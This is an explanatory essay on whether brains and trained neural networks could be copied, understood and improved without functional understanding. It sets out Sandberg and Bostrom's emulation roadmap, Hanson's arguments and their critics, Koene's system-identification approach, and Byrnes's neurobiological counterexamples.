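# Understanding and improving neural systems that were copied rather than designed

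## What it means to copy, understand and improve a neural system

A neural system is a network of connected units whose joint activity produces behaviour. Examples include animal brains and the artificial networks behind chatbots and image recognisers. Nobody designed the inner workings of either kind. Evolution shaped the brain, and an automatic training procedure set the connection strengths of the artificial network. People could therefore copy such a system into software, and see the copy behave like the original, without being able to explain why it works.

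Something of this kind already exists for the fruit fly. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes a program by the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) that models more than 127,000 neurons, using wiring from a map of a fly's brain. The modellers checked the program's activity against the feeding and grooming circuits that biologists had already worked out in real flies, and found that it matched. Biologists have no comparable account of much of the rest of the fly's brain, but the program runs those parts too.

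Whole brain emulation applies the same idea to an entire brain, modelling it in enough detail to behave as the original would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for doing this with the human brain, based on the hypothesis that the builders would not need to understand the whole system. That hypothesis is hard to assess until "copy", "understand" and "improve" are defined, because each word can mean several things.

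### Neurons, connectomes and trained networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. In many animals, it sends them as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Signals cross between cells at synapses, junctions where one cell makes the next more or less likely to respond. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly roughly 100,000 and a mouse about 70 million.

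A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), complete maps at this resolution exist only for small animals, including the worm and the adult fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

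A connectome mapped by electron microscopy contains very little information about the types and locations of signalling chemicals, receptors and ion channels. These determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires, so modellers have to get those values from recordings of living neurons or infer them.

A trained neural network is much simpler. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection strengths, called weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights start out random. A training procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand that code in an ordinary course.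 But the finished network consists of millions of weights, and in 2019 neither the two researchers nor anyone they knew could explain how it distinguishes cats from dogs, except by referring to the weights and the arithmetic.

### Emulation and simulation

Copying a neural system means reproducing its parts and their interactions closely enough that the copy works, whether or not anyone can explain why. This requires more than imitating what the system does. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for mimicking a system's outward results and "emulation" for mimicking, at some suitable level of description, the internal causal dynamics that produce those results.

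A footnote in the roadmap gives a formal version. Let a system have an internal state x that changes over time under the influence of inputs I, and let it produce outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f is the dynamics, the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. The function g computes the output from the state. A second system, with state X, dynamics F and output function G, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original only if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so outputs that match only because of a clever choice of G are not enough.

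Take a lamp that lights at every third press of a button. Inside, its state runs 0, 1, 2 and back to 0, and the lamp is on at 0. Here are two copies:

- Copy A runs a, b, c and back to a; its lamp is on at a.
- Copy B counts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without end; its lamp is on whenever the count divides by three.

Both copies give the correct output at every press. Copy A is an emulation, since renaming its three states turns its dynamics into the original's. Copy B is a simulation, because it has infinitely many states and no renaming can reduce them to three. The two copies differ in how well they can reproduce damage. If the original gets stuck in state 2, its lamp stays dark permanently. Copy A can get stuck in the corresponding state with the same result, but Copy B has no corresponding state. Testing a drug or a lesion on a copied brain therefore requires an emulation.

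Taken strictly, the definition excludes any chaotic system, because tiny differences at the start grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. They suggest a looser standard for brains, which are noisy anyway. The model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might just as well have done.

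The phrase "at some suitable level" is also important. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions, and the workshop's participants leaned towards the range between networks of spiking neurons and the chemical concentrations inside parts of a neuron. Stopping at any of these levels assumes scale separation, meaning that behaviour at a larger scale can be predicted without modelling the detail below it. An emulator of an old computer relies on this when it tracks the bits and ignores the electric currents that carry them. Whether brains have a level at which this works is an empirical question.

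Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably generate a false one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there is none. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, separate from whether a model is an emulation at all. Schons's minimum requirements for a faithful emulation include a verified wiring diagram, varied cell types, connections that grow and disappear, chemical signalling systems that interact, and a virtual body. Schons says no existing brain model is fully accurate biologically, so the fly program is at best an early step.

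Researchers do not all use these terms the same way. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) uses "emulator" for a network trained only to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour, at whatever resolution the recordings allow and with no explicit account of mechanism. Mitelut argues that such a network captures the brain's causal pathways implicitly. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, that would have to be shown separately, because a simulation can also predict accurately.

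### Knowing the parts, and three things called understanding

The roadmap distinguishes two kinds of knowledge relevant to building an emulation. Part-level knowledge, which the roadmap calls "detail knowledge", covers what the components are, how they connect and how each responds to its inputs. Functional understanding covers what the parts do for the whole and why their arrangement produces the behaviour. For a patch of cortex, a full wiring diagram with the response rule of every cell would be part-level knowledge, while an account of why the cortex has that wiring and not some other would be functional understanding. A person could logically have complete part-level knowledge without any functional understanding.

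Scientists ordinarily use the word "understanding" even more loosely. They claim to understand a system when they can predict what it will do, control it, or explain it, but in practice someone can have one of these abilities without the others.

The geocentric model predicted the positions of planets for a thousand years by stacking circles upon circles, but it did not explain their motion. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, compares it to a recent experiment. Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the results. The transformer predicted future positions very accurately. But when the researchers tuned it to output the gravitational forces, the forces made no sense, and the law they implied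 changed with the subset of data examined. The network had learned a collection of rules of thumb that happened to work for the solar systems in its training data.

Researchers can also sometimes control some of what a neural system does before they can explain it. Mitelut collects cases from brain surgery on awake patients in which electrical stimulation of brain tissue has produced emotions, visual images, speech and even the desire to act. In mice, researchers can make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then evoke perceptions by shining light on them. The experimenter knows where to stimulate and what will probably happen, but nobody can yet say how the stimulated tissue gives rise to a desire. These effects are also coarse, and fall far short of controlling a brain at will.

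Explaining a system requires finding causes, and one thing can predict another without causing it. The Transmitter's *Trading places* illustrates this with L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising the level of dopamine in the brain and can also cause headaches. A program could learn to use the headaches to predict when the Parkinson's symptoms will ease. But those symptoms stay eased when a painkiller removes the headache, so the headache did not cause the relief. On this view, a causal explanation consists of the predictive relations that still hold when someone intervenes, and finding them requires measuring and manipulating the system's parts.

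Lillicrap and Kording also require an explanation to be compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge positions in Go, although trained networks judge them better than any human champion. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may one day reason meaningfully about systems that can't be described so compactly, but they think nobody has done so yet.

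Neuroscientists who build models differ in which of these abilities they seek. In *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020) listed twelve goals, including cellular realism, behavioural realism, compactness and clinical relevance, and asked 113 scientists to rate 251 of their own papers against them. On average, the papers scored highest on interpretability and lowest on clinical relevance, but scores varied widely between papers. The sample was small and informal, but the results suggest that one modeller can call a brain model a success and another call it a failure because a detailed copy scores well on cellular realism but may score nothing on compactness.

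### Marr's three levels

In *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave the best-known account of what a full explanation would contain. He held that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register to show how they differ.

The top level is the problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing will cost nothing, that the order of the goods won't matter, that paying for two piles separately will come to the same total as paying for them together, and that returning an item will cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. The second level is the procedure, including how the device represents its inputs and outputs. A register typically uses decimal digits, starts from the right and carries. The third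 level is the physical realisation, in gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure with quite different hardware.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an answer at one level seldom determines the answers at the others. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone, because we can't make sense of feathers without aerodynamics. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr was separating kinds of analysis, not ranking wholes above their parts. His three levels are therefore not levels of size and should not be confused with the roadmap's eleven.

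Suppose a mechanic who has never seen a shop copies an old cash register gear by gear, and the copy gives correct totals. The mechanic knows every part, and anyone able to read the gears could work out how the machine adds. But the mechanic can't learn from the gears why it adds, because the reason lies in how people buy and sell. Understanding why a copied brain works as it does may well require similar outside facts, about the animal's habitat and evolutionary past.

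### Four grades of improvement

Improvement needs the same care, because some ways of making a system better ask almost nothing of the person who does it.

The most modest improvement is to run the copy faster, or to run more copies, which leaves the system itself unchanged. Schons mentions a basic human-scale model that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real-time speed, limited by the connections between the processors. Better computing hardware would fix that without any further knowledge of brains.

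The next step up is to train the copy, or to train many copies and keep the best. The copy then changes through its own learning mechanisms, if its builders reproduced them along with the wiring. The trainer needs suitable experience to give it and a way to score the results.

An experimenter can also change a setting in the copy that the original would not have changed by itself. For example, they might strengthen one class of synapse by 10%, test the copy, and keep the change only if performance rises. This requires knowing enough about the parts to tell which settings exist, and having a test that detects harm as well as benefit, but it doesn't require a theory of why the change helps.

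The most ambitious kind of improvement is to redesign the structure, for example by adding a new kind of memory or replacing a circuit with a better one. There are so many possible structures that blind trial and error looks hopeless for all but small changes, so the designer would want to predict what a new structure will do. For artificial networks, Lillicrap and Kording describe such knowledge as a description of a trained network good enough to let a programmer write an equally capable one without any training. In 2019 nobody could do this for image recognition or Go.

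### Undesigned systems

Brains and trained networks are undesigned in the sense that, unlike cash registers, they do not come with design drawings. Natural selection keeps whatever leaves more offspring, and training keeps whatever lowers the error. Neither process leaves a record of why a feature was kept, or favours arrangements that people would find easy to understand. But people do choose an artificial network's architecture, training data and measure of error, so only its learned weights are undesigned. Its units are also far simpler than living neurons.

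Researchers can also inspect trained networks more fully than brains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's internal operations and training history precisely and completely. For brains, Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Researchers can therefore have the complete knowledge of an artificial network's parts that builders of a brain emulation lack, and can study how much understanding of the network's function comes with it.

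It is still unknown whether people can make a working copy of an undesigned system before they understand how it works. If they can, they could measure and experiment on every part of the copy, but it is unclear whether this would lead them to understand it. It is also unclear what grade of improvement they could reach without that understanding.

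## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

Some researchers expect people to copy a brain long before anyone can explain how one works. They reason that copying requires knowing only how each small part responds to its neighbours, because a computer that runs all the parts together will reproduce the behaviour of the whole. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in the 1990s by comparing brains to software, and Sandberg and Bostrom later turned it into a plan with explicit assumptions.

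### Porting a program

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that computers might match the brain's processing power well before programmers could write software with human-level intelligence. People could then get such software by copying it from a brain. That order of events matters to Hanson's economic forecasts, but the argument for copying doesn't depend on it.

To make the transfer, researchers first learn to recognise small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, with limited internal states and limited ways of affecting one another. They find a "good enough" model of how each kind of unit changes state when other units act on it. They then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and assemble the models in the same arrangement on a computer. Hanson expected the result to respond to inputs much as the original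 would, though not in every detail. He compared the process to porting a program to a new machine, which requires a programmer to understand the program's language but not the program itself.

In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson described two ways to move an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Someone writing an emulator for an old games console has to get each of the console's basic instructions right, but doesn't need to have seen the games it will run. Hanson said that emulating a brain needs cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a signal-processing model of every kind of brain cell. He thought that none of these was good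 enough yet, but that all probably would be within about a century.

The console's engineers chose its instructions and know what each one does, whereas neuroscientists have to discover how each kind of cell responds. In 1994 Hanson argued that a good enough model must exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states survive small disturbances, though he allowed that the model might be hard to find. He also expected nearly correct copies to fail badly, and thought that one that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad.

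### Signals and the rest of the cell

The technology writer Timothy Lee objected that computers can be emulated only because people designed them. A computer's specification lists the details an emulator must reproduce, and the emulator can leave out the rest. Nobody has a specification for a natural system, so modellers have to guess which details matter. Lee expected small errors in each model neuron to build up across a whole brain, as small errors do in long-range weather forecasts.

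Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A signal processor maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs, but as a physical object it has far more degrees of freedom (independent ways its state can vary) than its signals use. If those other variables could easily disturb the signals, the relation would break down, as in a telephone that garbled speech whenever the room warmed up. A working signal processor must therefore keep its signals largely isolated from the rest of its physical state, except where it relies on random noise. Hanson expects brains to have this isolation because natural selection shaped them to process signals. He thinks the failures of weather forecasting are weak evidence about brains, since the weather does not process signals.

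Hanson applied the argument to single cells in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects the variables that encode mental states to be "rather physically isolated" from the many more variables that don't. Most brain signals are spikes, which are easy to tell apart from other physical changes, and brain cells are small and of limited complexity. Since the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, Hanson concludes that anyone who can emulate each cell can emulate the whole brain with proportionally more resources. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the passage in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, which disputes its conclusion.

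As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. He also noted that people can still do most jobs after a blow to the head or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He wanted copies good enough to replace human workers in most of the economy, and he thought the equivalent of a mildly drugged brain would meet that standard.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, pointed out that nobody made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built a device that does the ear's job in a very different way. Artificial ears therefore show that a brain can work with simplified input, but not that anyone can copy a circuit whose purpose is unknown. The drug example shows that brains tolerate some chemical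 interference, but also that brain chemistry affects mood and perception, so a modeller can't leave it out. And a living brain's ability to cope with a temporary disturbance doesn't show that a copy could cope with a small permanent error in every neuron.

Lee also thought Hanson had changed his position, because finding a brain's key signals sounds like understanding how it works. Hanson answered that copying a brain requires only a decent signal-processing model of each cell type. This is knowledge of the parts rather than of how the whole brain works, so his position is consistent. But he also said that biologists had good models of only some cell types.

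Lee argued that even perfect knowledge of the parts might not be enough if computing their joint behaviour took too long. His example was protein folding. Biologists knew the sequences and much of the chemistry but could not compute the folded shapes, and computer scientists consider the hardest cases of the general problem intractable. The example is weaker now because DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted many protein shapes accurately since 2020. However, AlphaFold learned from known structures and did not simulate the chemistry step by step, so its success does little to show that a bottom-up simulation of a brain would be feasible.

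The physicist Richard Jones made a related objection in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He wrote that a chip keeps its digital logic separate from its physics because engineers built it that way, and that a brain has no such separation. Processing information physically reshapes the brain's synapses, and Jones considers the molecule, rather than the neuron, to be the basic unit of biological computation. Hanson quotes the post in *Reply to Jones on Ems* and replies that evolution also produces separate modules, such as organs, and that engineers also have chips whose connections can change. He adds that, by Jones's reasoning, nobody could have replaced any organ's function without modelling its molecules.

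Only experiments on neurons can show whether a neuron's signals are separable from its chemistry. Organs show that evolution often produces separable parts, but we can't infer from them that the same is true within neurons. Hanson concedes that nobody knows how many signal variables a human brain has.

### A database of parts and a set of rules

Sandberg and Bostrom describe the copy as a database of all the necessary low-level information about a brain, together with local update rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. To build it, researchers map a brain's connectome, identify the cell types, and use images of the brain to estimate how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds. They then run the model on a computer connected to a simulated or robotic body.

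Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate how a brain could be copied without understanding how it functions. Suppose the brain combines the features of an object, such as its colour and shape, by making groups of neurons oscillate together. If the oscillations arise from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of those properties and connections will oscillate too, even if its builders don't know the theory.

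The plan depends on six assumptions about computation and neuroscience:

- Computability: a computer can calculate all the brain activity that makes a difference to behaviour.
- Non-organicism: the copyist needs to know the component parts and their interactions, but does not need a total understanding of the brain.
- Scale separation: at some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, a complete database is enough to reproduce what the brain does.
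- Component tractability: researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that people could actually build can run the model.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some of the body, but not all of the body.

Even if non-organicism is true, the copy could fail because another assumption is false. Lee's worry about computing time is about simulation tractability, and Jones's worry is about scale separation.

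### Scale separation and the level of detail

A computer has scale separation because a bit keeps its value as long as the voltage stays on the right side of a threshold, even if the currents fluctuate. A turbulent fluid lacks this separation because small eddies keep altering the large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow in detail without also simulating the small scale.

Brains may or may not have a cut-off, a scale below which a model can simplify the details. Sandberg and Bostrom note that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses, so very small events sometimes have large effects. They still think there is probably a cut-off somewhere. A simple rule for how a synapse changes in strength might replace its detailed chemistry, or chemical concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could replace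 individual neurons with minicolumns, which are small columns of neurons in the cortex. If there is no usable cut-off, they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

Sandberg and Bostrom propose to find out by trial and error how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers would emulate small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and compare each version with the original. If a version without molecular detail did everything relevant that the original did, emulating that piece would not require molecular detail.

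Copying a brain at a finer level requires less understanding of what its parts compute, but it is harder in practice because it takes more computing power. A model built from whole brain regions needs little computing power, but its builders must know what each region computes. A model built from molecules relies only on well-understood physics but needs an enormous amount of computing power.

The workshop's preference for a level between spiking neurons and chemical concentrations (levels 4 to 6 of the roadmap's eleven) came from an informal poll. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes, but that later ones could mostly do without them. For levels 4 to 6, participants thought a scan would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. These were the guesses of a small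 group of invited experts in 2007, and the question is still open. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and they recommended collecting very complete data from worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out.

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom also graded the possible results of the project.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
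|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
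| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of the species' typical behaviour and ability to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
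| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are collections of data and do not emulate anything. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave aside levels 6a to 6c, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test. Hanson's standard, a copy that can do a person's job, corresponds to 6a. A copy could fall well short of level 5 and still meet Hanson's standard, because an employer may not care whether a good worker has the original person's memories.

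Copying a brain without understanding it will succeed or fail at the step from level 2 to level 3. If scale separation and the other assumptions hold, a complete database with the right update rules should produce sleep, wakefulness and learning without any further insight from its builders.

### How much understanding the plan still needs

Sandberg and Bostrom say that copying a brain requires some understanding of how it works. Researchers can't measure everything, so they need theories to decide which data are relevant. They also need some knowledge of higher-level brain activity to test whether the copy is right. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to end up with a broad understanding of many low-level processes but still be far from understanding thought or behaviour.

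Brain chemistry shows why it is hard to know which details of a brain a copy needs. In 2008 biologists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond), and they were still discovering more. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation would probably have to include all neuromodulator interactions, because these affect mood, learning and perception. But electron microscopes reveal little about chemical states, so a modeller has to know that a chemical matters before building an instrument to look for it.

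Testing poses a similar difficulty. The roadmap calls for "ground truth" cases, in which biologists already know what the tissue does and can check a copy against it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the retina, which is accessible and fairly well understood. Researchers would therefore have to test the method on tissue they partly understand before trusting it on tissue they don't understand.

### Koene's alternative

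The neuroscientist Randal Koene took part in the 2007 workshop and supports brain emulation, but he thinks the roadmap leaves out a central step. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he said that it deals almost entirely with acquiring structural data and does not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from recordings of its inputs and outputs.

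Koene would treat the brain as a collection of black boxes. The researcher draws a boundary around a piece of tissue, decides which incoming and outgoing signals matter, records both, and fits a function that turns one into the other. Someone studying an unknown computer chip would do the same with its ones and zeros and would ignore the heat it gives off. Koene's model is the work of Ted Berger, who developed a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. Berger used Volterra expansions, a general way to describe a system whose output depends on its past inputs. For a single input x and output y, the formula begins:

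y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σ Σ k₂(a,b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

Here a and b are delays. The k₁ terms give the effect of each past input alone. The k₂ terms give the extra effect of pairs of past inputs, such as two spikes that arrive close together. The researcher chooses the k values that best reproduce the recordings and does not need to know why the tissue has those values.

The number of values grows quickly. For one input and a memory of 100 time steps, k₁ has 100 values and k₂ has 5,050 distinct values, and a piece of brain tissue has many inputs. Koene therefore wants to break the brain into many small boxes and use a connectome to determine how they fit together. He expects most of the data to come from one level of detail, with closer study of places where finer detail turns out to matter. He says an important early test would be to divide a small piece of tissue this way and see whether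 the fitted parts reproduce the function of the whole.

Koene accepts non-organicism, and like Hanson he thinks that brains have ways to keep their signals reliable, such as having redundant groups of neurons carry the same message. But he disagrees with the roadmap about evidence, because he doubts that structure alone will reveal what the parts do. He wants large-scale recordings from living brains as well as scans of dead ones. Zanichelli and colleagues support him, since they describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. They add that many different parameter settings often fit the same passive recordings, so researchers would also have to switch chosen neurons on or off and see how the others respond.

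Recording from a whole mammalian brain in such detail is far beyond current methods, while the main obstacles to mapping its wiring are cost and scale. Carboncopies, the foundation Koene started, therefore concentrates on using system identification to turn connectomes into working models.

### Training a copy on behaviour

A more radical proposal treats the whole animal as a black box. According to a reader's comment under Byrnes's essay, a group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" took this approach at a workshop on brain emulation. The group considered a detailed model of the brain's biology far too complex and costly, and wanted to aim directly for a copy that does the same things.

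In the commenter's example, researchers would fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, build a detailed simulation of the enclosure and the mouse's body, and train an artificial network to control the simulated body until it behaves like the real one. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, which means training a network to imitate another system from examples of its inputs and outputs. The commenter argues that behaviour indirectly encodes the structure that produced it, so training recovers some of that structure. On this view, networks trained on images with human-written descriptions have already distilled part of human vision.

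A copy of this kind could preserve habits, skills and preferences that show up often in the recordings, but it would be much less reliable about anything the recordings do not reveal. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that this is because a person's outward behaviour contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain behind it. Many different internal states would produce the same recordings, and training may select the wrong one. For example, if a mouse had learned to fear a certain smell but never encountered it during the recordings, its copy would probably lack that fear.

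By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, the result is a simulation and is unsuitable for testing the effects of brain damage. It might still do a job well enough to reach level 6a, but good performance would not show that it had reached level 5. Also training it on recorded brain activity, as Mitelut proposes, would rule out more incorrect internal states.

In the second stage of the Lo-Fi proposal, another network would learn to predict the settings of a trained mouse copy from a scan of that mouse's brain. If this worked, a scan could supply memories that the animal never showed in its behaviour, but the researchers would first need many mice that had been both recorded and scanned. They would also need a way to check the result. Another commenter under the essay doubted that anyone could verify a copy made from high-level behaviour, since it might imitate a person well for a long time and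 still differ in a way nobody had thought to test.

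## The case that a copy will fail without understanding

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Hanson about how to begin. He supports mapping a human connectome, together with as much other data as possible, which he expects to be the slowest and most expensive part of the work. Hanson would then find out how each kind of brain cell responds to its inputs and run the copy, whereas Byrnes would first reverse-engineer the brain, working out what its parts do for the whole and how they do it. He thinks researchers might then realise that their scan lacked essential data, and would have to go back for it before they could build anything that worked.

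Byrnes gives the example of neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex that have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal within the brain. The receptors presumably evolved for a reason, and a reverse-engineer wants to know how they help the mouse survive. There are hundreds or thousands of similar questions, and Byrnes doubts that anyone can build a working copy without answering any of them.

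### Two kinds of source code

Byrnes contrasts the two approaches by imagining the program each would produce. Copying without understanding would produce an enormous list of neurons and their connections. One entry might give neuron 782384364 certain coded properties and connect it to neuron 935783951 through a synapse with its own coded properties. A programmer could read every entry without learning what any of the neurons was for.

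Reverse-engineering would produce something like an unusually complicated machine-learning program. People could read its learning algorithms, and its variables would have sensible names such as "value function" (an estimate of how good a situation is) and "prediction error vector" (the gaps between what the system expected and what happened). The programmers would then load it with data from a scan of one person's brain. These data would hold that person's memories, beliefs and desires in giant tables of numbers that nobody could read.

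Byrnes does not require complete understanding either. His programmers would understand how a brain learns, but not what a particular brain has learned. Lillicrap and Kording made the same distinction for artificial networks.

### Neurons that synchronise without synapses

Byrnes's first example is the reflex that releases milk when young animals suckle. About 9,000 neurons in a rat's hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, make the oxytocin that triggers it. These neurons normally fire one to three spikes per second, out of sync with one another. During suckling, about every five minutes, they all fire a burst of 50 to 150 spikes within a few seconds, and the blood carries the resulting pulse of oxytocin to the mammary glands.

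For years nobody could explain how oxytocin neurons synchronized their bursts, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. For the answer, Byrnes cites *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network* (Rossoni, Feng and colleagues, 2008), which draws on 30 years of data. In its model, the neurons communicate through their dendrites, the branches that neurons ordinarily use to receive signals. Oxytocin neurons also store oxytocin in their dendrites and can release it there. The dendrites of several neurons lie side by side in bundles, and each model neuron has dendrites in two bundles.

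A burst develops in the model as follows:

1. Suckling "primes" the dendrites, gradually making more of their stored oxytocin available for release.
2. When a neuron happens to fire two spikes less than 50 milliseconds apart, its dendrites release some of that oxytocin into their bundles.
3. The oxytocin makes every neuron in those bundles easier to excite, so they fire faster and release more. Each neuron belongs to two bundles, so the burst soon spreads to the whole network.
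4. The burst uses up much of the available oxytocin. The neurons also release endocannabinoids, chemicals that weaken their incoming signals, and they fall silent for up to 20 seconds. They then return to their ordinary slow firing, and the stores build up again over the next few minutes.

With 48 neurons and 12 bundles, the model produced bursts of 50 to 70 spikes about every four minutes, close to what happens in rats. It also reproduced the puzzling result that injecting GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons, can trigger the reflex in a suckled rat, while stimuli that excite the neurons can stop it. In the model, this happens because constant firing drains the oxytocin stores before they are full enough to start a burst.

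When Rossoni and colleagues removed the priming, the bursts disappeared. A copy of these neurons that included only their synapses would fail in the same way. Each neuron might fire normally, but the group would never release a pulse of oxytocin. Byrnes points out that the researchers needed decades to reproduce the bursts from the properties of the cells, even though these neurons are unusually easy to study and everyone knew what the model was supposed to do. Describing the bursts from outside is far easier, and a programmer who only wanted the hormone pulses could approximate them with a timer.

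### A taste that matters hours later

Rats avoid a new food if they feel ill after eating it, even if the illness comes hours later. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association in the insular cortex*, which Byrnes cites, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) gave rats a saccharin solution and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Delays of one to three hours between the drink and the injection produced a strong aversion to saccharin, delays of four to eight hours produced a weaker one that faded sooner, and a delay of 20 hours produced none.

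Adaikkan and Rosenblum traced the strong aversion to a series of chemical changes in the insular cortex, a region that processes taste. A new taste switches on an enzyme called CaMKII, which stays more active than usual for about three hours and increases the number of certain receptors at synapses. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the drink weakened the later aversion, but blocking it four hours after the drink, an hour before the injection, made no difference. The paper identified a mechanism only for the three-hour period, although Byrnes describes it as finding two, one lasting three hours and the other eight. The rats' behaviour suggested a longer-lasting trace as well, but its chemistry remained unknown.

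More recent work has found part of the explanation elsewhere in the brain. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, recorded individual neurons in the amygdala of mice that drank a new flavour and began to feel ill 30 minutes later. About a third of the neurons responded to the flavour. Almost all of these became much less active once the mice stopped drinking, so continuous firing could not have preserved the memory. When the illness began, signals from the hindbrain reactivated mainly the neurons that had responded to the flavour.

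Byrnes concludes that a modeller may mistake the effects of a neuron's long memory for noise. Suppose the modeller tests a neuron assuming that its response depends only on the last few seconds. If the response also depends on what the animal tasted five hours ago, the same input will produce different outputs on different days. Koene's method of fitting a function to recordings would be hard to apply here, because a memory of eight hours contains 28.8 million one-millisecond steps. For a single input, the function would need 28.8 million values for the effects of individual steps and about 415 trillion for the effects of pairs of steps. A modeller could avoid this by adding one slowly changing variable to represent the enzyme, but would first have to suspect that such a variable existed.

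Byrnes accepts that few people would care if a copied person lacked taste aversion, but he suspects that similar mechanisms affect ordinary thought. For example, he recalls a concept more easily if he was thinking about it three hours ago than if he last thought about it yesterday. He remembers reading about a possible molecular basis for this but could not find the paper, so this part of his argument is conjecture.

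### Receptors with slow and varied effects

Byrnes's most general example is receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals. Ionotropic receptors are easy to model. When a signalling molecule attaches, a channel in the receptor opens and immediately lets charged particles through the cell's membrane. A metabotropic receptor has no channel and instead sets off a chain of reactions inside the cell, with an outcome that depends on which reactions can occur there. The chain might change how the neuron's synapses learn, which genes it uses or how much it makes of other signalling chemicals, and the effect might last for seconds or days. Byrnes concludes that a modeller would have to work out these chains by experiment for every kind of neuron that has metabotropic receptors.

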